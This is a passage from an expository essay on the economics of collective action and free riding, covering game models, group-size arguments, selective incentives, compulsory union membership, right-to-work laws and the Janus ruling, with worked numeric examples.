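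### When the game is chicken or assurance

Taylor and Hugh Ward argued in 1982 that, for many collective goods, people face a different game from the farmers' prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how one person ranks the four possible results for two people, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Who contributes | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Only the other person | 4 | 4 | 2 |
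| Only this person | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The game of Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Neighbours who share a road blocked by snow may face a similar choice. Each would like someone else to clear it, but would rather do it alone than leave the road blocked. Each is therefore better off contributing if nobody else will, so the claim that contributing never pays is false. The road may still stay blocked, because each neighbour can gain by convincing the others that she won't dig.

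In an assurance game, each person wants to contribute as long as the others do. Hovi's example is a suburb whose residents all want a quiet Sunday morning, which one lawnmower would spoil. Nobody can free ride, because a resident who mows loses the quiet too. Taylor does not count this as a collective action problem, since everyone prefers the result in which all contribute and has no reason to depart from it. Hovi is more cautious, because a resident who is unsure of just one neighbour may start mowing. If there are 20 households and each of the other 19 will keep quiet with probability 0.95, the chance that all 19 do is only 38%. A resident is then better off leaving her lawn alone only if she values quiet more than 2.6 times as much as mowing.

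Hovi shows that games with a threshold connect these cases. If one contributor is enough, members face a game like chicken, sometimes called the volunteer's dilemma. If the good needs everyone, they face an assurance game. In between, a member should contribute only if the good depends on her contribution, as it can in the group that needs 51 contributors out of 101. Jean Hampton (1987), in *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, also rejected treating every free rider problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Sollars (2003) explains in *Hampton on Free Riding* that she compared goods that come in a single step to the "battle of the sexes", in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Members likewise want the good but disagree about who should contribute. Once they have settled who will, none of them has a reason to change course, so Hampton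 thought they could reach a good result more easily than in a prisoner's dilemma.

These alternatives help small groups more than latent ones. Hovi argues that when newcomers do not reduce anyone's benefit and members can buy the good in any amount, the game is always chicken, since each member would buy some for herself if nobody else did. But a good can be worth its cost to a group and still be too expensive for any one member, as the rebate was for the 100 property owners. The game can also change with the number of contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone may prefer not to pay for a police force that millions of others support, but would join a local patrol if there were no police. Not contributing is then the better choice in her actual situation, but not in every possible one.

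### Repeated play

Someone who takes the others' choices as given assumes that they will not react to hers. That is true if everyone chooses once and at the same time, but farmers may have to pay for their lobby every year. Taylor's main reply to Olson is that when the choice is repeated, people can cooperate conditionally, contributing only as long as others have done so.

Suppose each of the thousand farmers pays $100 this year if everyone paid last year, and otherwise stops for good. A farmer who keeps paying gains $400 a year. If she stops, she gets $499.50 in the first year and nothing afterwards. Let δ be the value she now places on a dollar she will receive next year. Continuing to pay is at least as good if

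400/(1 – δ) ≥ 499.50,

or if δ is at least about 0.2. A farmer who puts even a modest value on the future should therefore pay, with no selective incentive and no concern for her neighbours. It is also an equilibrium for nobody ever to pay, however, and Taylor calls conditional cooperation "a very precarious business" because it requires people to know what the others have done.

Mistakes make the arrangement even more precarious. If each payment has a 1% chance of going missing, the chance that all thousand arrive in a given year is about 1 in 23,000, so the lobby will almost certainly collapse in its first year. The farmers could agree to overlook some missing payments and stop only when the number exceeds a limit. But then a farmer's payment protects the lobby only if the number of payments missing from the others is exactly at the limit, so she again faces the problem of whether her payment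 is pivotal.

Suppose she discounts the future at 5% a year. With a limit of 20, the number of lapses will hardly ever reach the limit, and paying protects only about $14 of her future income. With a limit of 5, the lobby will probably collapse soon whatever she does, and paying protects about $15. Only limits from 10 to 16 make it worth paying the $100, and all thousand farmers would have to know the limit and trust the count. If there are ten thousand farmers, and each still receives $500 when everyone pays, no limit makes paying worthwhile, because even the best one protects less than $50 of her income.

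Game theorists have proved more general results of this kind. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) shows that if what people observe reveals very little about any one person's action, they will play a repeated game almost as if they were playing it once. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) proves that cooperation is impossible when the amount of information per person is much smaller than the rate at which people discount the future. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) finds that in large anonymous populations whose members meet in random pairs, a few people who never cooperate can make cooperation impossible for everyone. Splitting into smaller groups can help, though members then lose some opportunities to trade.

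Small groups can also fail to cooperate. After the Second World War, seventeen countries set up the International Whaling Commission, which had no power to enforce its decisions. Its members often failed to agree on the quotas biologists recommended, and did not always observe the limits they set. By 1968, according to Taylor, only Japan and the Soviet Union were still whaling. Taylor also notes that even a sole owner who cares little about the future may hunt a slow-breeding species to extinction, so free riding may not be the whole explanation.

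### Caring about the outcome and caring about one's part

Olson left guilt and self-respect out of his theory. Taylor defends a restriction of this kind, arguing that a theory that allows any motive can explain any behaviour, and so explains nothing. But people clearly have motives besides their own gain, and two of them affect the argument in different ways.

The first is concern for the outcome, including what it means for other people. When a farmer pays $100, her neighbours together gain $499.50. If she counts a dollar to a neighbour as worth *w* dollars to herself, paying is worthwhile when

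0.50 + 499.50*w* > 100,

which requires *w* to be only about 0.2. Fairly mild altruism is enough, because a tiny gain to each of many people adds up to a large one. Taylor thinks that the idea of imperceptible contributions misled Olson about altruism.

Even an altruist has to ask what her contribution will change. Suppose she cares about all 101 members of the earlier group as much as about herself. If each of the others contributes with probability 0.4, she should contribute as long as the good is worth at least about as much to each member as her contribution costs her. If the probability is 0.3, the good must be worth about 760 times as much. She also has no reason to contribute if she is sure that enough others will, since her money could do more good elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, which had hundreds of members,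 few if any of whom can have had a personal stake in the death penalty. A member who cared only about abolition could still have left the others to pay the subscriptions.

The second motive is concern for doing one's part. A farmer who thinks it wrong to leave the bill to her neighbours achieves her aim by paying, even if the lobby fails or would have succeeded without her. If doing her part is worth the cost to her, the argument fails regardless of the size of the group or her chance of being pivotal. If she is instead concerned for the outcome, the argument fails only if the expected benefit of her contribution to everyone she cares about, weighted by how much she cares, exceeds her cost.

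A sense of fairness can also discourage people from contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people's reluctance to be a "sucker" whose contributions others exploit. This reluctance can keep someone from contributing even when she would gain by it. Her duty to contribute may therefore depend on what others do, though not on whether her own contribution is pivotal.

Taylor's worry about empty explanations remains if researchers infer a sense of duty only from people's contributions. A better test is to vary how much each contribution achieves. People who care only about the outcome should give less as their effect shrinks, while people who want to do their part need not. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people provided a collective good much as small groups did, although each contribution had almost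 no effect. Some contributors may have been doing what they saw as their part, but others may have overestimated the difference they made.

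## Whether free riding grows with the size of the group

Laboratory groups of 100 have contributed much as small groups do, which casts some doubt on Olson's best-known claim, that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". He reasoned that as a group grows, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, the group becomes harder to organise, and the others are less likely to notice if one person does nothing. These changes need not happen together. For example, a new member can make a group harder to organise without reducing what the existing members get.

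The claim that larger groups do worse is also ambiguous. It could mean that they get less of the good in total, fall further short of the best amount, or leave each member worse off. As a group grows, some of these outcomes can improve while others get worse.

### What a newcomer takes

Ann owned half of her group's $1 million of property and paid for a tax rebate of $2.50 per $1,000 by herself. Suppose people with another $1 million of property join the group. Ann's share of the benefit falls from a half to a quarter, but each unit of rebate ($1 per $1,000) is now worth twice as much to the group. She still saves $500 per unit, so she still buys 2.5 units, and no existing member loses anything. But the best level for the group has risen from 5 units to 10, so the group now gets a quarter of the best amount instead of half.

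Now suppose the campaign wins a rival good, a lump sum of $1,000 per unit that the government divides among the owners in proportion to their property. In the original group, Ann again receives $500 per unit and buys 2.5 units. After the newcomers arrive, she receives only $250 per unit and buys 1.25. Olson's argument about shrinking shares therefore shows that a larger group will get less of a rival good, but not that it will get less of a non-rival one. He dismissed his own exception, for goods cheap enough for one member to buy, as "empirically trivial".

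Olson gave rivalry a much larger role in explaining why groups that seek an exclusive good want fewer members and groups that seek an inclusive good want more. The same organisation can want both, as when a trade union calls for working-class solidarity but uses apprenticeship rules to keep new workers out of its own trade. Olson also allowed for goods in between, where newcomers crowd the existing members slightly but the group still welcomes anyone whose dues make up for the loss.

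If an inclusive group gains from newcomers who contribute and loses nothing to those who don't, growth alone cannot make its members worse off. This is hard to reconcile with Olson's general claim about size.

### More of the good, but further from the best amount

In *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, Chamberlin (1974) showed that a larger group will normally provide more of an inclusive good than a smaller one. His argument depends on the income effects that Olson left out of his basic model. A member who gets an hour of someone else's work for free will usually want more of the good, so she cuts her own work by less than an hour. Each new contributor therefore adds more than the others withdraw, and the total rises. With an exclusive good, crowding counteracts this effect, and Chamberlin found that the total falls as the group grows.

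An example from *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) illustrates the inclusive case. Flatmates each have ten hours to divide between leisure and cleaning. Each cleans until her hours of leisure are twice the flat's total hours of cleaning. With *n* flatmates, each cleans for 10/(2*n* + 1) hours, although all would be best off if each cleaned for 3 hours 20 minutes.

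| Flatmates | Hours each cleans | Total hours | Best total | Total as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.67 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 4.76 | 33.3 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.98 | 333 | 1.5% |

Free riding gets worse down the table, yet someone with nine flatmates has a cleaner flat and more leisure than someone living alone. *Decisions of Public Goods Game* uses the example to explain why large households are messy, but the explanation works only if more residents make more mess. If cleanliness depends on the hours of cleaning per resident, the flatmates will choose the same hours as before, and a household of ten will get less than half an hour of cleaning per resident.

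The one remaining defence of Olson against Chamberlin's result is that large groups may want different and more expensive goods than small ones, so that what they provide falls further short of their needs. Chamberlin thought this possible but knew of no evidence for it.

### How many people it takes

Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that Olson had mixed up two ways of classifying groups, by size and by whether any member gains from acting alone. According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of student notes on the book, Hardin replaced the number of members, *n*, with *k*, the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain by providing the good on its own. A group is privileged if *k* is 1 and latent if *k* is larger, and *k* does not logically depend on *n*.

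Two groups of 100 property owners can have different values of *k*. If the owners hold equal shares of $1 million of property, *k* is 15, because a subgroup needs just over 14.1% of the property to gain anything. If instead Ann, Ben and Carla keep their property and 97 people join them with property of their own, *k* is 1.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argued that larger groups often need fewer contributors. They disagreed with Olson about which goods are typical. Lobbying for a tax loophole costs about the same whether it benefits one company or a thousand, and they thought most of the goods that social movements seek are like this. They accepted Olson's conclusion for goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of users. But they found such goods so rare outside markets that they had to invent an example, in which university rules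 open every computer terminal to the whole department.

Their main argument is that a larger group is more likely to include someone willing and able to pay for the good alone. Suppose a university computer centre can join an international network if one user pays the fee, and one user in 100 is willing and able to pay it. The chance that a centre has at least one such user is about 10% with ten users, 63% with 100, and almost 100% with 1,000.

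This calculation assumes that anyone willing to pay will do so, but if several users are willing, each may wait for another to pay, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the fee is a fifth of what the connection is worth to each willing payer, the willing payers know how many of them there are, and they all pay with the same probability. In equilibrium, the chance of a connection is then about 62% with 100 users and 84% with 1,000. The larger centre is no longer almost certain to get a connection, but it is still more likely to get one than the smaller centre.

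The same reasoning applies when several people must share the cost. Oliver and Marwell imagined a $125 software package and users who would give $5 on average. If everyone would give exactly $5, buying the package takes 25 people, however many users there are. If a few would give much more than the rest, it takes at least 15 contributors among 100 users, nine among 1,000 and seven among 10,000, because a larger group has more people willing to give large amounts.

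Without such differences between members, a larger group can do worse even when the good is non-rival. In *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, Nöldeke and Peña (2020) studied Palfrey and Rosenthal's threshold game with identical members and a fixed requirement of at least two contributors. They proved that in the best equilibrium where everyone contributes with the same probability, both the chance of getting the good and each member's payoff fall as the group grows. If two contributors are enough and contributing costs a fifth of what the good is worth to a member, three people get it 96% of the time, ten people 79%, and very large groups about 72%. With the same threshold, if contributing costs more than about 37% of the good's value, a large enough group gets nothing. Olson's claim therefore holds for identical people who have no way to settle who should act.

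### When groups compete

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, analysed contests in which groups compete for a prize and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each person chooses her effort by weighing its cost against her own expected gain. Part of the prize may be a benefit that every member of the winning group enjoys in full, such as a change in the law, and part may be a sum that they divide equally.

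The result depends on how quickly effort becomes more costly. Let η be the percentage by which the cost of one more hour rises when a member works 1% more. If η is 0, every hour costs her the same. If η is 1, the cost of an extra hour doubles when she doubles her effort. Let θ be the fraction of her benefit from winning that does not shrink when others join. A larger group is at least as likely to win as a smaller one if

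θ ≥ 1 – η.

Suppose a group grows by 1%. Each member's benefit from winning falls by (1 – θ)%, so she cuts her effort until the burden of an extra hour has fallen by the same percentage. This means cutting her effort by (1 – θ)/η per cent. If that is less than 1%, the newcomers' effort more than makes up for the reduction.

In a contest between two groups, one four times the size of the other, Esteban and Ray's equations give the larger group these chances of winning:

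| η | If the winners divide the prize | If every winner enjoys it in full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 74% |

Suppose a group of ten competes with a group of 40 for $4,000, which the winners divide among themselves. If η is 0, as Olson in effect assumed, the smaller group wins four times out of five. If η is 3, the larger group wins twice as often as the smaller one, although each of its members works only half as hard as a member of the smaller group. Its members can still expect less money, about $67 each compared with $133 in the smaller group, before counting the cost of their effort. Esteban and Ray proved that members of larger groups always end up worse off when the whole prize is divided, and better off when everyone in the group enjoys all of it.

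The realistic value of η depends on what people contribute. A volunteer's tenth hour in a day is harder to give than her first because it leaves less time for everything else, while a company that can borrow freely may find each extra dollar no harder to give than the last. Esteban and Ray therefore expected large groups to form over issues such as welfare payments, where poorer people mostly give time, and small ones over tariffs, where rich contributors give money. They did not test this, but they pointed out that if small groups were generally stronger, rulers would gain nothing by dividing their opponents.

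Their result also depends on the first minutes of effort being almost no burden, which lets a huge group win through tiny contributions. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, added a small fixed cost of taking part, such as the trouble of finding out where to send a donation. If the good is sufficiently rival, large groups then fail to provide it, as Olson said. Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, found that the larger of two groups can also do better when its members' efforts make one another more productive, provided this effect is strong enough relative to the rivalry of the prize.

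### Organising and noticing

Olson's other two reasons do not depend on rivalry. He argued that in a larger group even a subgroup is harder to find and organise, and that its members will keep bargaining with everyone else in the hope of spreading the cost. Oliver and Marwell replied that the cost of organising depends on how many people contribute, not on how many benefit. Seven contributors are easier to coordinate than 15, though they may never meet if they belong to a group of 10,000 strangers. Oliver and Marwell admitted that interested people who are scattered at random will seldom act together. They thought such scattering was less common than it sounds, because rich donors tend to know other rich donors, and the residents a new expressway would harm most live along its route.

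Coordinating existing members well can also matter more than recruiting new ones. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examines groups that coordinate their behaviour to influence a learning algorithm, and represents poor coordination as "noise". A collective of 0.25% with 10% noise had more success than one of 0.5% with 40% noise.

Olson cited the sociologist John James as evidence that small groups are more effective. James found that, at a bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. But a bank official told James that committees should be small when one expects action from them. The bank may have chosen each subgroup's size to suit its task, so the averages do not show that small size made people contribute.

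*How Millions Coordinate at Scale* (2024) has more direct evidence from r/place, a shared online canvas on which Reddit users formed coalitions to draw pictures. In all three editions of the event, the median participant did much less in coalitions of more than 1,000 people than in those of 100 or fewer. Olson would predict this if people make less effort when nobody notices them, but large coalitions may also attract more casual participants. Lower effort per person also doesn't mean that large groups achieve less. Oliver and Marwell cite research in which the number of students was the only significant predictor of campus demonstrations. A large university can have more demonstrations than a small one even if each of its students is less likely to join.

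Olson's claim survives as a claim about how far a group falls short of the best amount of the good. When contributions add up and members act separately, a larger group will usually fall further short, and each member will usually give less. The group will get less of the good in total mainly when newcomers reduce what existing members receive, or when identical members cannot settle who should contribute. For someone deciding whether to join, the number of other beneficiaries matters only if it changes what she receives, what her own contribution adds, or whether anyone will respond to it.

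## Selective incentives and compulsory membership

A selective incentive can make joining worthwhile without changing the size of the group or the value of its cause. Let *c* be what contributing costs a member, *e* the value to her of the extra collective good that her own contribution brings, and *s* the value of the reward she would receive or the penalty she would avoid. Joining then pays if

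s + e > c.

The selective incentive *s* must exceed the $99.50 that each of the thousand farmers would otherwise lose by paying. The total value of the tariff does not appear in the condition. If the campaign became twice as effective, *e* would rise only from 50 cents to $1, and *s* would still have to exceed $99.

Threatening to fine every farmer $100 for not contributing costs the lobby very little if they all contribute. A reward costs it something each time a farmer contributes. A cash reward cannot work at all, because a farmer gains only if she gets back more than the $100 she paid, which leaves none of her money for the campaign.

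The reward must therefore be worth more to members than it costs the organisation. Suppose crop insurance costs the lobby $60 per farmer, and a farmer values it at $120. If she pays $100 for a membership that includes the insurance, $40 goes to the campaign and she gains $20.20, of which 20 cents is her benefit from the campaign. But if a commercial insurer sells the same policy for $60, she gains $60 by buying it there. She will join only if the cheapest rival policy costs more than $99.80.

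Olson acknowledged in a footnote that an organisation in a perfectly competitive market would have no surplus to spend on selective incentives. He thought most markets were less competitive, and that a lobby could also win lower taxes or other favours for its own business. Even so, the organisation needs something that its members value and that nobody else can sell them as cheaply, which is a demanding requirement.

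### Lobbying as a by-product

Olson had to explain why some large groups have powerful lobbies. He observed that the unions, farm organisations and professional associations behind the largest American lobbies all did something besides lobbying, and argued that people joined for that. He called their political power a "by-product" of these other activities. An organisation that only lobbies lacks this source of members because, in a democracy, it can seldom force people to join, and it sells nothing they would miss. If Olson is right, membership should rise and fall with an organisation's services rather than with the popularity of its politics.

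The American Medical Association (AMA) lobbied on behalf of all doctors but offered many of its services only to members. Local medical societies helped to defend their members against malpractice suits, and one doctor who lost his membership after founding a cooperative hospital also lost his insurance. In a survey in Michigan, 89% of doctors received the AMA's journal and 70% read a state society's journal, while fewer than 30% read any other medical literature. University professors got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies, so the American Association of University Professors had little to withhold from non-members. Olson thought this was probably the main reason it had far less power than the AMA. The comparison lends his explanation some support but doesn't settle the matter, because doctors and professors also differ in income and in how much a new law can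 cost them.

The history of the American Farm Bureau Federation allows a better test. The Federation grew out of county associations that many states required before they would help pay for a "county agent", a government adviser who taught farmers better methods. Agents gave members priority. The Federation had 466,000 members in 1921. An agreement then limited what the agents could do for it, and membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even though the Federation had helped pass laws that farmers liked. Economic hardship among farmers could also explain the decline.

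The Illinois Farm Bureau had a tenth fewer members than Iowa's in 1925 but twice as many by 1933. It controlled cooperatives that sold supplies and insurance, and it generally paid their refunds only to its own members. Many farmers would have lost more in refunds by staying out than they would have saved in dues. Other states copied the arrangement, and from 1953 the American Farm Bureau Federation had more than 1.5 million members. Olson added that the Federation seemed to grow fastest when its policies were least popular, judging by polls and elections.

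If people join for the insurance, the number of members is a poor measure of support for the lobby. A farmer who dislikes its politics is still better off staying as long as the refunds exceed the dues, so the leaders can take positions that their members would reject.

The National Farmers Organization tried to recruit farmers without offering business services, advertising that it "insures your income instead of your car". Olson wrote that if it ever kept prices up by getting farmers to hold back their crops, without violence or other selective incentives, that would tend to refute his theory. All its attempts had failed by the time his book appeared.

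### Why union members vote for compulsion

Workers can free ride on a strike as well as on dues, because a strikebreaker is paid while the strikers get nothing. Olson concluded that large unions depend on compulsion, mainly through the closed shop, where an employer hires only union members, and the union shop, where new employees have to join the union. Both practices are old, and the carters of New York apparently had a closed shop in 1667.

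Olson supported this with the timing of union growth. American unions grew from 447,000 members in 1897 to 2,072,000 in 1904, while strikes for union recognition rose from 140 to 748 a year. He called such evidence suggestive rather than definitive, and growing unions can also call more strikes. A few unions also relied on rewards. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, paid its members sickness, unemployment and retirement benefits. Olson thought that competition from state welfare and commercial insurance had since made such benefits a weaker selective incentive.

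Union members' votes are better evidence for Olson's account. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 allowed a union shop only if the union won a secret ballot with a majority of everyone eligible, not just of those who voted. The Act's sponsors apparently hoped that workers would often reject compulsion. In the first four months, unions lost only four of 664 ballots, and more than 90% of the employees voted for compulsory membership. Over four years, unions won 97% of the ballots.

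Yet the same workers hardly took part in their unions. In the local unions that Leonard Sayles and George Strauss studied, often fewer than 5% of members came to meetings. Another survey found that attendance in a district of the machinists' union had collapsed once the union stopped fining absentees. Only 29% of the members were satisfied with the attendance, and the surveyors thought members inconsistent for complaining about something they could fix by going to meetings.

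Olson called these workers "a model of rationality". Each of the thousand farmers would likewise have a reason to vote for a rule that made them all pay, but no reason to pay without one. Voting also takes less time than attending a meeting, a few minutes rather than an evening.

Workers who voted against compulsory membership also had to join, so the ballots do not show that compulsion was good for everyone. Olson compared union dues to taxes and argued that someone who opposes the union shop only because it is compulsory should also oppose taxes that pay for the police. He thought the debate should instead be about whether a country would be better off with stronger or weaker unions.

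### Social pressure and federations

Friends and colleagues can also supply selective incentives, because they can snub one person and welcome another. Olson expected this to work only in groups small enough for people to know one another and notice who isn't helping. He pointed out that the most productive farmer in a farming community usually has the highest status, even though his large crop does the most to lower everyone's price.

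A large group can use social pressure if it is a federation of small ones. A national union can give each local branch a reason to belong by offering expert advice and a share in a strike fund, and the branch's members can then press one another to pay. By the 1960s this pressure was becoming harder to apply, because many branches had more than a thousand members. Olson accepted that propaganda in the mass media might create similar pressure among strangers, but somebody would have to pay for the propaganda before the group had any funds.

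### When union fees became voluntary

A union that wins majority support in an American workplace has to represent everyone in the bargaining unit, including workers who do not join. The Taft–Hartley Act let states pass "right-to-work" laws, which allow these workers to refuse to pay the union. Such a law removes the penalty for not paying but leaves the collective good in place, so it comes close to a direct test of Olson's theory. Olson expected that enforcing these laws "would bring about the death of trade unions".

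Unions have survived right-to-work laws, but with fewer members. In *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2021) tracked wages and union membership in five states that had adopted such laws within the previous decade. They also compared industries, since the laws should matter most in highly unionised ones. They found with both methods that the laws reduced unionisation and wages. The Manhattan Institute's *Workers, Wages, and Economic Mobility* cites the economist William Moore's survey of earlier research, which put the long-run fall in unionisation at 5 to 8 percentage points.

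Researchers agree less about wages. The Marxist Sociology Blog's *Right to Work Laws Really Work* (2024) reports a study that followed the same individuals from 1968 to 2019 and found that their wages fell by about 5% after their state passed a right-to-work law. Its author acknowledges that most earlier research found a negligible effect. In *The Effects of “Right to Work” Laws on Wages*, Rinz studied the laws that followed the Taft–Hartley Act and concluded that their average effect was probably small and slightly negative, with some signs of a larger effect in highly unionised sectors.

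Wages may also fall for reasons other than free riding. Fortin and colleagues used the laws to estimate how much unions raise wages, assuming that the laws affect wages only by reducing unionisation. Their estimate was 0.35 on a logarithmic scale, more than twice the 0.16 from an ordinary regression. They suspect the assumption is wrong, because employers without a union may pay more to keep one out. A law that makes unions less threatening would then lower wages even where nobody had belonged to one.

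Another reason state laws are an imperfect test is that states where unions are already losing support may be more likely to pass them. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Janus v. AFSCME*, in June 2018, partly avoids this problem because it applied at once to state and local government employees in every state that still allowed compulsory fees. Bloomberg Law's *Unions Fend Off Membership Exodus in 2 Years Since Janus Ruling* (2020) explains that public-sector unions could until then charge non-members an "agency fee", which was lower than full dues because it did not cover political activity.

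The ruling raised the extra cost of joining. Suppose full dues were $600 a year and the agency fee was $480. Before the ruling, a worker who had to pay $480 anyway could become a member for another $120. Afterwards, she could pay nothing as a non-member, so joining cost her the full $600.

Most people who had paid only under compulsion stopped paying. The Commonwealth Foundation, an advocacy group critical of these unions, reports in *Pa. Union Membership Declines Post-Janus* that Pennsylvania's largest public-sector unions lost 31,800 fee payers and gained 500 members in the first year after *Janus*. The Mackinac Center, another such group, reports that the American Federation of Teachers announced it had lost 84,600 fee payers in 2018 but gained 88,500 new members. The union's figures do not show how many of the new members were former fee payers and how many were newly hired teachers.

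The best evidence on existing members comes from *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Janus* (Bagchi, 2026), which uses payroll-type records obtained from 17 state and 376 local governments. With each government weighted by its initial number of members, dues-paying membership fell by about 9% in the first year and 15% by 2021. Part of the later fall came from a smaller workforce, and adjusting for that reduces the total to 13.5%. State governments lost about 22% of their union members and local governments about 10%. The study compares the same governments before and after the ruling and has no unaffected comparison group, so the pandemic may have contributed to the later losses, though it cannot explain those of the first year.

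*Janus-Faced Consequences of Ending Agency Fees* (Lizzeri 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, does have a comparison group. It uses household surveys from 2002 to 2025 to compare 23 jurisdictions that the ruling affected with 22 states where public employees already had right-to-work protection. The share of free riders hardly changed for five years and then rose by about 3 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with Bagchi's first-year fall. One possible reason is that people who leave a union tell surveyors that no union contract covers them, although one still does.

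The two studies also disagree about wages. Bagchi found no noticeable effect, while Lizzeri found a fall of about 3%, most of it within a year. The fall was similar for workers with and without union coverage, and no larger where unions stood to lose more revenue. Lizzeri infers that governments expected unions to lose political influence and held down pay in advance. The result held under several statistical methods, but the same pattern could appear if something unrelated to unions had slowed public pay growth in those states.

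According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), unions represented 8.04 million public-sector workers in 2025, and 7.28 million of them, about 90%, were still members even though none of them had to pay. The survey missed October because of a government shutdown, but that could not change the figures much. The figures overstate people's willingness to pay in one respect, because a union that loses most of its members may also lose its right to bargain, and its workers are then no longer counted.

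Olson was therefore right that ending compulsion would reduce membership, but he greatly overestimated by how much. His theory can explain why some members stayed, since unions still offer them services and help with grievances, and colleagues can still put pressure on one another. Bagchi found smaller losses among schoolteachers, police officers and firefighters, whose occupations have a stronger culture of union membership. AFSCME, the union in the case, had begun a programme of one-to-one conversations with workers before the ruling, and the American Bar Association's *Impact of Janus on the Labor Movement* suggests this as one reason why losses were not worse. But members also stayed if they did nothing, and some surely paid because they thought they should. Membership counts do not show how many stayed for each reason.

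### Paying for rewards and punishments

Selective incentives require somebody to collect the dues, run the insurance scheme or confront the colleague who doesn't pay, and everyone in the group benefits from the contributions that result. Each member would like to leave this work to others, which is second-order free riding. According to this objection, Olson has only moved the problem from paying for the tariff to paying for the incentives that make farmers contribute.

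A commercial by-product, where one is available, answers the objection that someone must volunteer to supply the selective incentive. If a cooperative's insurance covers its own costs, the staff who sell it are paid from the proceeds. The objection has more force against fines, picket lines and social pressure.

The cost of selective incentives depends on how many people respond to them. In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver (1980) showed that rewards are effective for motivating a few contributors, and punishments for getting everyone to contribute. An organisation has to reward each contributor, so the cost rises with the number of contributors, unless one reward can serve everybody, as a newsletter can. It has to punish only those who refuse, so a threat costs almost nothing if everyone complies. Oliver also found that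 groups often use punishment unevenly and in cycles, and that it can create enough hostility to disrupt the cooperation it is meant to enforce.

Pressing someone else to contribute can also be a much smaller sacrifice than contributing. Suppose a farmer can make her neighbour pay $100 by threatening to stop lending him a harvester, and she would pay up to 20 cents to avoid the awkward conversation. His $100 brings her 50 cents, so the threat is worth making, although paying $100 herself is not. She may still hope that another neighbour will speak to him first, but she has far less to gain from waiting than from not paying.

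This farmer is a hypocrite, since she makes others pay but does not pay herself. But if her neighbours threaten her in the same way, she will pay too. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing a rule can be surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in following it, and concluded that hypocrisy may help collective action start and last. The union ballots fit this well, since workers who would not give up an evening for a meeting were willing to vote that everyone, themselves included, must pay.

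Pressure from other members can also discourage contributing. If a union gives a prize only to its most active members, each volunteer reduces the others' chances of winning it. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms* (2006) uses computer simulations to show that members who compete for rewards in this way can develop norms against contributing.

### Who starts the organisation

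Compulsory membership requires an organisation that can enforce it, so it cannot explain how the first union began. Olson replied that unions started small, in trades such as building, printing and shoemaking, where a few workers could act together without compulsion. Once a union existed, it could make membership compulsory, expand and join with others. The Farm Bureau had government funding from the start. Neither explanation shows how a large group could organise without a small nucleus or a patron.

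Several writers therefore turned to political entrepreneurs, people who organise a group because they expect personal gain, such as money, office or standing. Norman Frohlich, Joe Oppenheimer and Oran Young developed the idea in *Political Leadership and Collective Goods* (1971), and Olson discussed it the same year in an appendix to his own book.

He wrote that an entrepreneur in a small group can save bargaining time and suggest a way to divide the costs that nobody else has thought of. Ann, Ben and Carla gained $1,825 between them when Ann bought a tax rebate alone, and could have gained $2,450 by sharing the cost of a higher one. An organiser who charged $100 to arrange this could have left all three better off.

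Such bargains cannot work in a latent group, because each member still does better by staying out of them. Olson wrote that a successful entrepreneur in a latent group is "above all an innovator with selective incentives". Donald Kirkpatrick, the lawyer who designed the Illinois Farm Bureau's cooperatives, fits this description. Olson expected many people to try to organise large groups because the possible gains are so great, but he also expected many of them to fail.

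This makes the theory better at explaining which organisations last than at predicting which will appear. It does imply that some groups are easier for an entrepreneur to organise than others. In his later dictionary entry, Olson noted that the unemployed cannot make membership a condition of having a job, and have no workplace where they naturally gather. Doctors and lawyers usually organised before manual workers, and skilled workers before unskilled ones.

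A group may also get some of what it wants without organising. The economist Richard Wagner pointed out that politicians who need votes may pass laws that help consumers or farm labourers, even if those groups have no lobby. Olson agreed, but he thought the special-interest laws that democracies pass showed how much more organised groups still gain than unorganised ones.

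## Critical mass and conditional pledges

The condition for joining, *s* + *e* > *c*, can become easier to meet as more people join. This doesn't happen for the thousand farmers, because none of the condition's terms depends on how many others pay. In a strike, however, the cost *c* usually falls as more workers walk out, because an employer cannot easily dismiss them all. In other cases *e*, the value to a member of what her own contribution adds, rises because later contributions achieve more than earlier ones. Each person who joins then makes joining more attractive to others, which can lead more of them to join.

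The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, compared such situations by drawing two curves. They show a person's payoff from joining and her payoff from staying out, depending on how many others join. In the farmers' case, the curve for staying out is always $99.50 higher. Joining becomes the better choice only if the curves cross.

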